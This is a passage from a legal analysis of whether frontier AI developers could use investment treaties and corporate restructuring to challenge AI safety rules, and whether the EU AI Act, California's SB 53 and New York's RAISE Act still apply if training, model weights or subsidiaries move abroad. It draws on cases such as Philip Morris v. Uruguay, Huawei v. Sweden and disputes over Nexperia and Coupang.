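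The gap is also wide in places attracting data centres. Quinn Emanuel lists Microsoft's $15.2 billion investment in the United Arab Emirates, Google's $15 billion AI hub in India and a planned 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia for xAI, a frontier developer. UNCTAD lists no American BIT with any of these countries. It lists a framework agreement on trade and investment with Saudi Arabia, but such agreements set up talks between governments and do not let companies sue.

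A dispute in South Korea shows that American investors will use a US treaty against a technology regulator. Greenoaks and Altimeter, two US investment firms with shares in the e-commerce company Coupang, announced in their *Notice of Intent to Bring Arbitration Claims Against the Republic of Korea* (2026) that they would bring claims under the US–Korea free trade agreement. Financial News (2026) reported that they allege losses from the government's investigation into a huge leak of personal data at Coupang. MLex's *Coupang's US investors drop USTR petition, still pursue arbitration under FTA* (2026) reports that the firms withdrew a related petition to the US government in March but kept their arbitration plans.

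The notice is dated 22 January 2026, which Eftekhar says is the day Korea's general AI law came into force. An American AI developer with a Korean subsidiary could use the same agreement to challenge that law.

It might still want a holding company elsewhere. Lightfoot and colleagues explain that the US–Korea agreement limits fair and equitable treatment to the minimum standard in customary international law, which is harder to breach than the broad promise in many older treaties. A developer may therefore restructure to get a stronger treaty even if a weak one already covers it.

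### Could a developer sue its own government?

Halden may worry most about regulation in the United States, where it has its headquarters, its staff and most of its computing power. Suppose it sets up a Singaporean company, transfers its American data centres to that company, and has the company sue the United States over the licensing rule. Lawyers call this a round trip, because the money starts in the United States and returns there as foreign investment.

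Halden could not use its Dutch company for this because the United States has no investment treaty with the Netherlands. It would need a home state such as Singapore, South Korea or Estonia.

The majority in Tokios Tokelės allowed a claim of this type because the treaty's nationality test depended only on where the company was incorporated. Halden would be unwise to rely on that decision, because the United States has often insisted on denial of benefits clauses. Under a clause like CAFTA's, Halden's Singaporean company would need substantial business in Singapore to be sure of protection.

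It would also face the objection raised in Cascade to domestic investors who give their own business a foreign nationality. If it paid for the business only with its own shares, as Clive Palmer's Singaporean company did, a tribunal might find that it had made no investment.

A developer whose parent company, management and shareholders were really foreign would have a better claim, but that would take far more than adding a subsidiary. Any claimant would also have to consider the effect on its business. Lightfoot and colleagues observe that suing the government of a key market will often be unattractive. A frontier developer also depends on its home government for export permission, power connections and sometimes contracts.

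### Halden and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act can illustrate the effect of timing. Suppose Halden has a subsidiary with staff and servers in an EU country that has an investment treaty with Singapore but none with the United States. Halden transfers the subsidiary to a Singaporean company, then challenges the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, which include documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessment. Assume the Singaporean company does substantial business in Singapore, but Halden can't show an independent business reason for the transfer.

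McLaughlin dates the Commission's proposal for the Act to 21 April 2021. That draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which arrived later in the process:

| Date | European Union | Halden |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2020 | The Commission publishes a white paper suggesting binding rules for high-risk uses of AI | |
| June 2020 | | Possible transfer |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | |
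| 6 December 2022 | The member states, in the Council, agree a position that would extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems at a later stage | |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament votes for duties on providers of "foundation models" | |
| October 2023 | | Possible transfer |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators agree on duties for general-purpose models | |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and the Council sign the Act, which enters into force on 1 August | |
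| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to new general-purpose models | |
| March 2026 | | Possible transfer |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce these duties with fines | |

#### A transfer in June 2020

This transfer should survive an abuse objection whether the test for foreseeability is a "very high probability" (Pac Rim) or "a reasonable prospect" (Philip Morris). In June 2020 the Commission had only published ideas for consultation, and they concerned risky uses of AI, such as recruitment, not the models behind them. The host state could cite Cascade to argue that an investor need not foresee the exact measure, but Halden had no conflict with any authority in 2020.

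The practical weakness of this scenario is that a newer developer such as Anthropic, founded in 2021, would have had little or nothing to transfer when a transfer was safest. Established companies such as Google already had large European businesses to restructure by then.

#### A transfer in October 2023

The outcome probably depends on which wording is used. Halden's company owns the subsidiary eight months before the Act is signed, so the timing objection fails. But Parliament has already voted for duties on the companies that make these models, and the Council's text also allows for some. Such duties therefore look like a reasonable prospect, so Halden would probably lose under the Philip Morris test.

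Halden has a real argument under the Pac Rim test. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules on foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Halden could argue that the duties were not very highly probable at the time of the transfer in October, because three of the largest member states were still resisting them a month later. The host state would answer that the disagreement was mostly about how to regulate these models, and that the Philip Morris tribunal gave little weight to ordinary political uncertainty.

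Halden could also argue that it foresaw the law but not a dispute, because it expected the duties to be light. This might help it answer an abuse objection, but it would hurt the rest of its case, because a company that calls the duties too mild to cause a dispute would struggle to show that they destroyed the value of its investment.

The result could differ if Halden had no European business before October 2023 and then entered the market through its Singaporean company, spending new money on offices and servers. The abuse cases mainly concern investors who moved an existing business, or bought one with a dispute attached, to gain a treaty claim. Cascade does not rule out protection for a genuine investor who knowingly takes a risk. Developers still expanding abroad can therefore plan treaty coverage for new projects with much less risk than for existing ones.

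#### A transfer in March 2026

Halden would be too late to challenge the Act itself. The EU adopted it almost two years before the Singaporean company owned anything in the host country, so the timing objection succeeds and foreseeability doesn't matter.

Halden might instead challenge a later decision, such as a fine in 2027 for failing to assess a model's risks. The Singaporean company would have owned the subsidiary before that decision, so a tribunal would have to consider whether the restructuring was an abuse. If Halden had already been arguing with regulators in March 2026, it would probably lose under either test. If it had been complying with the Act, a fine would have been possible but not very highly probable, and it might succeed under Pac Rim. Under Philip Morris, the outcome would depend on whether new enforcement powers alone create a reasonable prospect of a claim. Treating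 them as enough seems too broad, since that would apply to every company the Act covers.

#### Who would the respondent be?

All three versions share a problem that Philip Morris did not have in Australia. The Singaporean company would rely on a treaty with one EU member state, but the duties come from an EU regulation that the Commission enforces. The older treaties bind the state, not the Union. The host state helped make the law through the Council but could not have refused to apply it. Halden would have to persuade the tribunal that the state is still responsible, which is easier if a national authority took its own action against the subsidiary.

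### Advice to data-centre investors

Law firms already recommend treaty planning to investors in AI infrastructure. In its note of 30 June 2026, Quinn Emanuel advises them to "structure early and with substance". The firm recommends that investors settle their treaty coverage before they commit money, and place permits, land rights and power contracts in a company that could bring a claim. It also recommends that the investment committee's papers record the commercial reasons for the structure and the date of the decision. Finally, it advises investors to keep evidence of officials' promises, watch for treaties that governments are ending or renegotiating, and consider political-risk insurance.

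This advice is sound in light of the awards, since substance helps against denial of benefits, while early timing and good records help against the abuse objection. But Quinn Emanuel has a commercial interest in persuading investors that they need it. The PDF version of the firm's note is labelled "Attorney Advertising", and the firm sells both treaty planning and representation in the disputes that may follow.

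Quinn Emanuel names no AI developer that has followed this advice. Lightfoot and colleagues list 14 technology disputes, from IBM's claim over unpaid computer leases in Ecuador to Huawei's case against Sweden, but none concerns AI regulation or was brought by a frontier AI developer. *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, a note by the law firm White & Case, treats AI cases as something tribunals may face in the future. Eftekhar, however, thinks AI disputes may already exist.

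The lack of known claims is weak evidence of how many developers have restructured, because the structure usually becomes public only when someone sues. Philip Morris's reasons for its transfer, for example, came out only in the arbitration. A developer could have put a Singaporean or Swiss company above its foreign data centres years ago for tax reasons, treaty reasons or both, and outsiders could not easily tell which.

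## Would a treaty claim against an AI safety rule succeed?

If Halden's Dutch company overcomes the objections to jurisdiction, it must still show that the host country broke a promise in the treaty. No tribunal has yet issued an award on an AI safety rule, so the closest guidance comes from awards on cigarette packets and satellite spectrum, and from four disputes since 2020 in which technology investors have brought or threatened claims against governments.

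### What the investor has to show

Fair and equitable treatment is the promise that investors can most easily invoke. Halden would argue that the rule was arbitrary, that officials gave it no reasons or hearing, or that the government had led it to expect something else. Such expectations come partly from the law in force when the investor invested. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*, a legal commentary on a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, explains that tribunals value stability but allow an "acceptable margin of change" in the law. A government does not automatically breach the treaty by misapplying its own statute. In Gavrilović v. Croatia, the tribunal required "a blatant disregard of the applicable law", a malicious misapplication of it or a complete lack of good faith.

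Indirect expropriation has a higher threshold, because the investor has to prove a "substantial deprivation" of its rights. Losing control can be enough even if the business keeps running. The tribunal in Sempra v. Argentina gave the example of a state that manages a company's day-to-day operations. Higher costs and lower profits are not normally enough.

National treatment requires the host state to treat a foreign investor at least as well as a local one in like circumstances. The claimant has to find a similar local company, and the two sides often argue mostly about whether the two are comparable.

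### The power to protect public welfare

Older treaties rarely explain how these promises apply to health and safety rules, so states rely on earlier awards, above all Philip Morris v. Uruguay (2016). Uruguay had required health warnings on 80 per cent of the front and back of cigarette packets. It had also allowed each brand to sell only one variant, so that smokers would not think Marlboro Gold was safer than Marlboro Red. Philip Morris sued under Switzerland's treaty with Uruguay, through Swiss companies and its Uruguayan subsidiary, Abal, which had withdrawn seven of its thirteen variants. The ICSID tribunal rejected every claim and ordered the claimants to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs.

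On expropriation, the arbitrators considered Abal's business as a whole and found no substantial deprivation, because it was still selling cigarettes at a profit. They also relied on the police powers doctrine, under which a state does not expropriate an investor by taking a genuine, proportionate and non-discriminatory measure to protect public welfare.

On fair and equitable treatment, the arbitrators found that Uruguay had never promised to leave its tobacco rules alone, and that a company selling a harmful product should expect stricter rules over time. They gave the health authorities wide discretion and accepted that Uruguay, a small country, could rely on the evidence behind the World Health Organization's tobacco convention without commissioning its own studies. They asked whether the rules were reasonable when Uruguay adopted them, not whether the rules had since reduced smoking.

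One arbitrator, Gary Born, dissented on the single-variant rule. No other country had such a rule, and he thought Uruguayan officials had adopted it with so little study that it was arbitrary. His objection could carry more weight against AI safety rules, because decades of research link smoking to disease, whereas governments write AI safety rules partly to prevent harms that have not happened yet. A government that consults, cites expert assessments and records its reasons would have a much stronger defense than one that can only say AI is dangerous.

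Tribunals also disagree about how far police powers extend. In Tecmed v. Mexico (2003), Mexico refused to renew a hazardous-waste landfill's permit after local protests. The tribunal held that this was an expropriation because the site had not seriously endangered health or the environment, so closing it without compensation was disproportionate.

### A testing and reporting duty

Suppose the host country requires developers to test models above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities and to report the results before release. Halden would almost certainly lose an expropriation claim, since it can comply and keep selling. A claim for breach of fair and equitable treatment would be little stronger. Leading developers already run such tests, so Halden could hardly argue that a reasonable investor would not have expected a law requiring them.

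Halden's case improves if an official promised to exempt it from new rules. A minister's letter exempting its data centre from new AI licensing for ten years, for example, might count as a specific assurance. Officials could also cause a dispute by mishandling Halden's reports. If a ministry passed Halden's test results to a local competitor, Halden would have a claim over its trade secrets even if the duty to report was lawful.

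A national treatment claim is less straightforward, because a neutral threshold may in practice apply only to foreign companies. In most countries, no local company trains models that large. But Halden would then have no local company in like circumstances to compare itself with, and the government could easily explain the threshold on safety grounds. The claim becomes serious if the government drafted the threshold at one level and then raised it just enough to exempt a national developer.

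### An order to withdraw a model

An order to withdraw a model from the market does more damage, and it usually affects one company. Suppose a regulator clears Halden's model in March and orders its withdrawal in September, after users get around its safeguards on biological weapons.

Halden would rely on the March clearance. LexBlog's *Legal Analysis of the Nexperia Case in the Netherlands* (2026) makes a similar argument for Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner. It argues that the Dutch government created expectations by approving Wingtech's takeover and later defeated them. The post cites Thunderbird v. Mexico, but the investor lost that case, largely because it had described its gaming machines incompletely when it asked a ministry whether they were legal. The clearance would therefore help Halden only if Halden had given the regulator the full facts. A newly discovered danger would also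 give the regulator good reason to change its mind.

Much would then depend on procedure. A tribunal would probably accept an emergency suspension without a hearing if the regulator explained its evidence soon afterwards, heard Halden's reply and lifted the order once Halden had fixed the problem. If the regulator disclosed nothing, or kept the order in place after independent testers had confirmed the fix, Halden could compare it to the Mexican authorities in Tecmed.

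Whether the order is an expropriation depends on what else Halden sells in the country. If it offers several models and loses one, it is in much the same position as Abal. If the withdrawn model brings in nearly all its local revenue, Halden could show a substantial deprivation, and the state would have to rely on its police powers. A short suspension would rarely amount to a substantial deprivation.

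### A ban on one foreign supplier

A rule that names a company is the easiest kind to challenge. For example, the host country might bar telecoms operators and public bodies from using Halden's model but let them use a local model of similar ability. Huawei v. Sweden, a real case, raises most of the same issues.

In October 2020, the Swedish telecoms regulator barred the four operators bidding for 5G licences from installing products from the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE in the central functions of the new networks. The operators also had to remove the suppliers' existing equipment from those functions by January 2025. The licences run until the end of 2045. Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) alleges discrimination, unfair treatment and expropriation.

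The discrimination claim compares Huawei with Ericsson, its Swedish competitor. The fairness claim alleges a sudden change of position. The regulator stated in May 2020 that it saw no reason to exclude particular suppliers, and one operator reported that the security authorities had confirmed this on 3 September. The authorities recommended excluding Huawei 27 days later. Huawei says it never saw their reports before the decision and had no chance to answer them. These are Huawei's own allegations, but if they are accurate, the procedure is the weakest part of Sweden's case. The expropriation claim looks harder to win, because the ban covered certain network functions and Huawei's Swedish company still had more than 300 research staff and consultants when Huawei sued.

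Sweden's obvious answer to the discrimination claim is that Huawei and Ericsson are not in like circumstances. White & Case notes that Chinese law requires Chinese organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. Tribunals have respected national security concerns before. In Global Telecom v. Canada, the arbitrators showed Canada considerable deference when it cited national security to stop an Egyptian company from converting its non-voting shares in a joint venture into voting shares.

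A host country could use the same reasoning against Halden, because the US CLOUD Act requires companies under American jurisdiction to hand over records in their possession. This would be a good reason to keep Halden's model out of the defence ministry, but it would hardly justify stopping a supermarket from using it to write advertisements. The wider the ban, the more it looks like protection for the local developer.

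### Security exceptions

Some treaties let a state depart from its promises in order to protect its essential security. Two tribunals interpreted such clauses in claims over the same contract and reached opposite conclusions. Antrix, a company wholly owned by the Indian government, had agreed to lease satellite spectrum to Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders. In 2011 the government had Antrix cancel the agreement, citing the needs of the armed forces among other public uses.

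Devas's Mauritian shareholders sued under India's treaty with Mauritius. According to White & Case, the tribunal attributed 60 per cent of the cancellation to essential security and reduced the damages accordingly. Deutsche Telekom, another shareholder, sued under India's treaty with Germany, and its tribunal rejected the security defence altogether.

The treaties' wording explains part of the difference. The Mauritian treaty exempted measures "directed to" protecting essential security, so India mainly had to show that this was its aim. The German treaty exempted them only "to the extent necessary", and the arbitrators were not convinced that India had needed to cancel the contract.

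AI rules will often have mixed aims too. Suppose the host country orders Halden to withdraw its model, partly because it could help users design pathogens and partly to protect local jobs, and Halden loses $500 million. If a tribunal attributed 60 per cent of the order to security, as in Devas, the state would owe $200 million. Under the German wording, it might owe the full $500 million. The Devas approach would be harder to apply to AI. The arbitrators in that case could look at how much spectrum India had set aside for its forces, but no comparable quantity shows how much of a ban on a model is about security.

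Halden's choice of home state could therefore affect the merits as well as jurisdiction. Its lawyers would prefer a treaty with no security exception, such as the one between China and the Netherlands. The state would then have to rely on the general defence of necessity in international law, which requires a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest and no other way to prevent it. A precautionary safety rule would rarely qualify, because its purpose is to act before the peril is imminent.

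Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler presided over the Deutsche Telekom tribunal and now presides over the Huawei tribunal, so Sweden may have to explain in detail why no measure less restrictive than excluding Huawei would have worked.

### How far the disputes have got

Only Huawei has brought its dispute before a tribunal. The hearing ended in London on 5 December 2024, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) allowed final submissions on costs until 20 June 2025. White & Case described the case as still under way in 2026, and no award appears to be public. The other three investors have given notice of their disputes but do not appear to have started arbitration.

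| Dispute | Agreement | Latest known step | Position of the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and Sweden | China–Sweden BIT | Awaiting an award | Chinese parent of the Swedish company |
| Wingtech and the Netherlands | China–Netherlands BIT | Notice in October 2025; claim still only a possibility in August 2026 | Chinese parent, with a Hong Kong company in the group |
| Hikvision and Canada | Canada–China BIT | Threat of a claim in 2025, alongside a case in Canada's Federal Court | Chinese company, banned from operating in Canada |
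| Coupang's investors and South Korea | US–Korea free trade agreement | Five investors gave notice in January and February 2026 | Shareholders in the American parent |

#### Wingtech and the Netherlands

On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister used an emergency law from 1952 to gain the power to block or reverse Nexperia's corporate decisions. He feared that Wingtech would move production and intellectual property to China. In October, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal imposed its own restrictions at the request of Nexperia's non-Chinese executives. The minister suspended his order in November, but the court's measures remained in force.

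*Wingtech pursues international arbitration against Dutch state over Nexperia seizure* (Sterling, 2026) reports that Wingtech is seeking up to $8 billion. By comparison, Nexperia made a profit of $331 million in 2024. Wingtech's notice opened a six-month negotiation period, which expired in April 2026, but in August *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (Global Times, 2026) reported that Wingtech still described treaty proceedings as something it might start. The dispute has since grown in other courts, and *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is now claiming $2 billion from its own parent and three other defendants.

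Wingtech's claim has two main weaknesses. Wolters Kluwer's commentator doubts that there was an expropriation, because in the weeks before the suspension the minister had not used his new power to block anything. The commentator considers a fair and equitable treatment claim more plausible. The lawyer Onno Hennis, quoted in Techzine, says Wingtech's losses may come from the court's measures and not from the minister's order. The Netherlands is responsible for its courts too, but tribunals seldom hold a state liable for a court ruling unless the court denied the investor justice.

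Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) reports that Wingtech and its Hong Kong subsidiary, Yuching, brought a separate lawsuit in China. If Yuching holds the shares in Nexperia, the Netherlands could argue that Wingtech, the Chinese parent, has only an indirect investment and that the treaty does not cover it.

A government that wanted to stop an AI developer from moving model weights abroad might issue a similar order. Most treaties promise that investors can transfer their money freely, and in Karkey v. Pakistan the tribunal extended this promise to ships because the treaty defined investment to include movable property. Halden could try the same argument for its weights, though files that it can copy are very different from a detained ship.

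#### Hikvision and Canada

In June 2025, Canada ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to cease all operations in the country. According to White & Case, the government cited the risk of espionage, because Chinese law obliges the company to assist state security bodies. This is the clearest case of substantial deprivation among the four disputes, because the order closes Hikvision's whole Canadian business. Hikvision will have difficulty getting to the merits, however, because Canada's treaty with China excludes some national security review decisions from arbitration. Hikvision needed no restructuring to use that treaty, since it covers Chinese companies directly. If it had invested through a company in another country, it might have been covered by a treaty without that exclusion.

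#### Coupang's investors and South Korea

Coupang is an American-listed company that does most of its business in South Korea. In November 2025, it discovered that a former employee had gained access to about 33 million customer accounts. Greenoaks and Altimeter argue that he kept data from only about 3,000 of them, and that the government used the breach as a pretext to attack a foreign competitor. In their notice, they compare Coupang with Naver, a Korean competitor. The competition regulator fined Coupang more than $100 million and Naver $23 million for altering search results to favour their own products. They also quote the prime minister urging regulators to act "with the same determination used to wipe out mafias".

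Comparing two fines does not prove discrimination, because the companies may differ in size, sales and conduct. In an interview for *Coupang uses US lobbying to frame Korean sanctions as discrimination* (Lee, 2026), the Korean lawmaker Min Byoung-dug says that the sanctions concern Coupang's conduct, not its American ties, and points to penalties against Korean companies. The Korean government has disputed a US congressional report that took the investors' side.

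The data protection regulator fined Coupang in June 2026. Yonhap's *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026) puts the fine at 423 billion won (about $315 million). The legal maximum is 3 per cent of annual sales, or almost 1.1 trillion won on Coupang's average sales of 36 trillion. Regulators can leave out unrelated sales, so the true maximum may be lower. Even so, the gap between the fine and the maximum weakens the claim that the penalty was wildly disproportionate.

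The investors' claim is vulnerable because they own shares in an American parent company rather than in the Korean business it owns. Axios' *U.S. investors sue South Korea over Coupang "discrimination"* values Greenoaks' shares at over $1.1 billion, about 3 per cent of the company. South Korea could argue that the investors have no investment in Korea, or that they are suing for losses that Coupang itself should claim. They can answer that the agreement covers assets investors own indirectly, but a parent company suing over its own subsidiary would avoid the argument.

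An AI developer should expect similar treatment after a serious incident, such as a theft of model weights. Officials will be under pressure to punish the company publicly, and if it is foreign, their angry statements can later help it prove discrimination, even if the penalty was justified.

### Does the threat of arbitration deter regulation?

Critics argue that governments weaken or abandon rules for fear of treaty claims, an effect known as regulatory chill. *Dutch groups join Europe-wide push to end treaties* (2026), published by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that campaigns against these treaties, gives the example of a government that shuts down a harmful gas field and then faces a claim for billions. The example shows that regulation can become expensive, but the government did close the field.

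Better evidence comes from governments that hesitated. In 1998, Canada withdrew a ban on trade in the fuel additive MMT and paid its American manufacturer, Ethyl, about $13 million to settle a NAFTA claim. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would wait until the legal challenges to Australia's plain packaging law were resolved before bringing its own into force, and did not pass the law until 2016. Uruguay's government considered softening its tobacco rules after Philip Morris sued in 2010, but kept them after Michael Bloomberg's foundation offered to help with the legal costs.

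None of these cases isolates the effect of a treaty claim. Canada had also lost a domestic case that several provinces brought against the MMT ban, and Australia was defending plain packaging at the World Trade Organization as well as before an arbitral tribunal. New Zealand eventually passed its law.

Other governments have gone ahead despite threatened claims. Australia passed its plain packaging law after Philip Morris had given notice of its claim. South Korea's regulator imposed its largest ever fine on a single company five months after the investors' notice. The chairman of the country's competition regulator has said enforcement will continue regardless of nationality. Sweden kept its ban on Huawei after the company gave notice of a dispute.

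When a government backs down, other pressure may explain it better than the treaty claim does. The Dutch minister suspended his order five weeks after Wingtech served its notice. But Calatayud and Kirby, in *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*, report that he acted after meetings with the Chinese authorities. China had also restricted exports of chips that European carmakers needed. An arbitration that might lead to an award years later was a much smaller worry. South Korea also faces pressure from its investors' home government. Lee (2026), in *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks*, describes how the Coupang case has complicated negotiations with Washington.

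Public cases probably understate how often the threat of arbitration deters regulation, because a ministry that quietly drops a draft rule seldom explains why. For the same reason, nobody can tell how often the cause was fear of arbitration rather than lobbying or cost. There is evidence that a pending case can delay a similar rule elsewhere, and that a government with little money for lawyers is more likely to give way. Critics usually claim more than this, but the evidence does not show that the threat of arbitration usually stops a determined government.

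#### Paying for a rule or losing it

Even a successful treaty claim would normally leave the safety rule in force, whereas a national court can strike it down. Investors often use both routes at once. Huawei's Swedish subsidiary asked a Stockholm court to set aside the ban, while its parent seeks compensation through ICSID. Coupang is challenging about 620 billion won in fines in a Seoul court, according to The News International's *Coupang files lawsuits to contest record $462 million South Korean data breach* (2026). Its shareholders are threatening a separate claim for the lost value of their investment.

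States can also owe compensation for security rules without a treaty. A Danish court ordered the state to pay the telecoms operator TDC NET about $12 million over the forced removal of Huawei equipment, because the court found that the removal went beyond regulation (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*). TDC NET was a Danish firm with no investment treaty to rely on.

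Investors still use the prospect of damages to influence policy. Greenoaks and Altimeter told South Korea that they would claim billions unless it stopped its measures and let Coupang operate normally. Such threats are more persuasive when the possible award is larger. A testing duty might cost Halden a few million dollars a year, so most governments could afford to pay even if they lost. A ban on large training runs that leaves a $5 billion data centre idle could lead to a claim for most of that sum, and every other foreign developer with a site in the country could bring its own.

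## Do safety rules still apply if training, weights or subsidiaries move abroad?

Halden may prefer to escape a safety rule rather than claim compensation for it. Whether it can do so by training its next model abroad depends on which connection to the regulating state makes the rule apply.

### Four things a rule can attach to

The hypothetical American licence for large training runs would let officials act before a dangerous model exists, but it would apply only to training in the United States.

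A rule on selling or using models in a state covers Halden for as long as it keeps its customers there. The drawback is that the rule may not apply until the model goes on sale.

A legislature can also regulate certain kinds of developers, such as companies that have trained a very large model. Such rules can cover what a company does with a model internally. But the legislature has to decide whether a subsidiary's training or revenue counts as the parent's.

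Finally, a rule can apply to the hardware. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included a threshold for data centres that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but US export controls on advanced chips also apply to hardware. Such rules usually bind the owner of the machines, often a cloud company, and can't easily reach chips that another country already has.

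### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models depend mainly on where a model is supplied. Under Article 2, they apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider does this when it first makes the model available there in the course of a commercial activity, which can include offering a free service. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give examples such as paid access through an API, a downloadable file and a chatbot on a website.

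This test gives the same result wherever the model is trained or its weights are stored. If Halden serves a paying customer in Lyon from a server in Virginia, it has supplied its model in the EU. The Act can also affect training abroad. Providers need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to the preamble, this applies wherever they copied the training material.

Using a separate subsidiary also makes little difference. A provider is a person who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. If Halden's subsidiary trains a model and Halden sells it in Europe as its own, Halden is the provider.

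Article 2 also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. A system is a finished application, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Without this provision, a European employer could avoid the rules by having a contractor abroad run the program and send back the rankings. Because the provision concerns systems, it does not by itself trigger the duties that apply to models.

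#### Someone to answer for the provider

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised EU representative before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and responds to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

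The representative gives the Commission an address in Europe but few assets to seize. The Commission's stronger sanctions are restricting or withdrawing the model and fining the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article on these fines refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention its group, so a group might try to reduce its exposure by making a subsidiary with little income the provider. The Commission would probably answer that the group is one business, as it does in competition cases.

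If Halden clearly excludes the EU market, the Commission's guidelines shift responsibility to any European company that builds the model into its own product anyway. The Act still covers the product, but that company will know much less than Halden about how the model works.

#### The research exclusion

The Act does not cover research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Halden could therefore train and test a model in Paris largely outside the Act, without moving anything abroad.

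If Halden later sells a model, the first exclusion only postpones the duties. The provider's documentation has to describe how it trained and tested the model, including the work it did before the sale.

Providers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into line with the EU AI Act. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned the rules on high-risk uses, not the duties on general-purpose models.

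### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) regulates frontier developers. It defines one as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition doesn't mention where the training took place, and no clause limits the Act to models in California.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it deploys a new frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the Office summaries of any risk assessments of its internal use of its models.

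The missing territorial clause is of limited help to California. The state's courts presume that a state law does not govern conduct entirely outside the state unless the legislature shows that it should. The courts also need jurisdiction over the defendant, which is easy to establish for a company with its head office in San Francisco and hard for a foreign laboratory with no business in the state.

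If Halden sells its foreign-trained model to Californians, the state has a much better case. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the farms were in other states. By the same reasoning, a state can probably require information about a model its residents use, wherever the developer trained it.

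#### Counting affiliates

A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same person, directly or through intermediate companies.

Suppose Halden sets up a foreign subsidiary, Halden Research, that trains its models but has no income, while Halden earns $2 billion a year from selling them. Halden Research still counts as a large frontier developer under SB 53, because its parent's revenue is added to its own. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates might include major investors. On the Act's wording, that should be true only of investors who control the developer, but the Act does not define control.

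SB 53 combines revenue across a corporate group but does not combine training. If Halden's subsidiary, Halden Research, trained the model, Halden could argue that it only sells a model someone else developed. Halden could also argue that Halden Research never deployed the model, because deploying means making it available to a "third party" and a parent company may not count as one.

This argument would probably fail. If Halden's staff in San Francisco planned the run, Halden itself arguably "initiated the training". Halden Research also makes the model available to customers through its parent. The Act requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, and exempting a developer because it sells through another company would hardly serve those purposes. But no court appears to have decided the point.

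The revenue test also leaves out a well-funded laboratory that has no sales yet. It has the basic duties if it trains a large enough model, but SB 53's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses almost the same definitions as SB 53, but under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* it applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State".

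The words "in part" make the limit fairly loose. A model that Halden trains in Norway but sells to New York banks is deployed in New York on any natural reading, even if the weights never enter the state. A model that engineers in Manhattan helped design is arguably developed in part in New York.

New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so if Halden Research trains a model and Halden sells it, the state can argue that the two together are the developer. SB 53 has no such wording.

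A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement must list everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more if the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, but only holders of at least half if the group is publicly traded. The developer must file again whenever it transfers ownership of the model, so Halden could not transfer its weights to a foreign subsidiary without telling the regulator. The penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, plus any assessments owed. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

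New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the state's official code in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the law in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought it closer to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original covered only models above 10^26 operations whose training had also cost over $100 million in computing.

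### Federal pre-emption

An American developer might escape both state laws without moving anything, because Congress can override them. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it or that it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress replace those laws with a light federal framework. Congress had earlier considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it.

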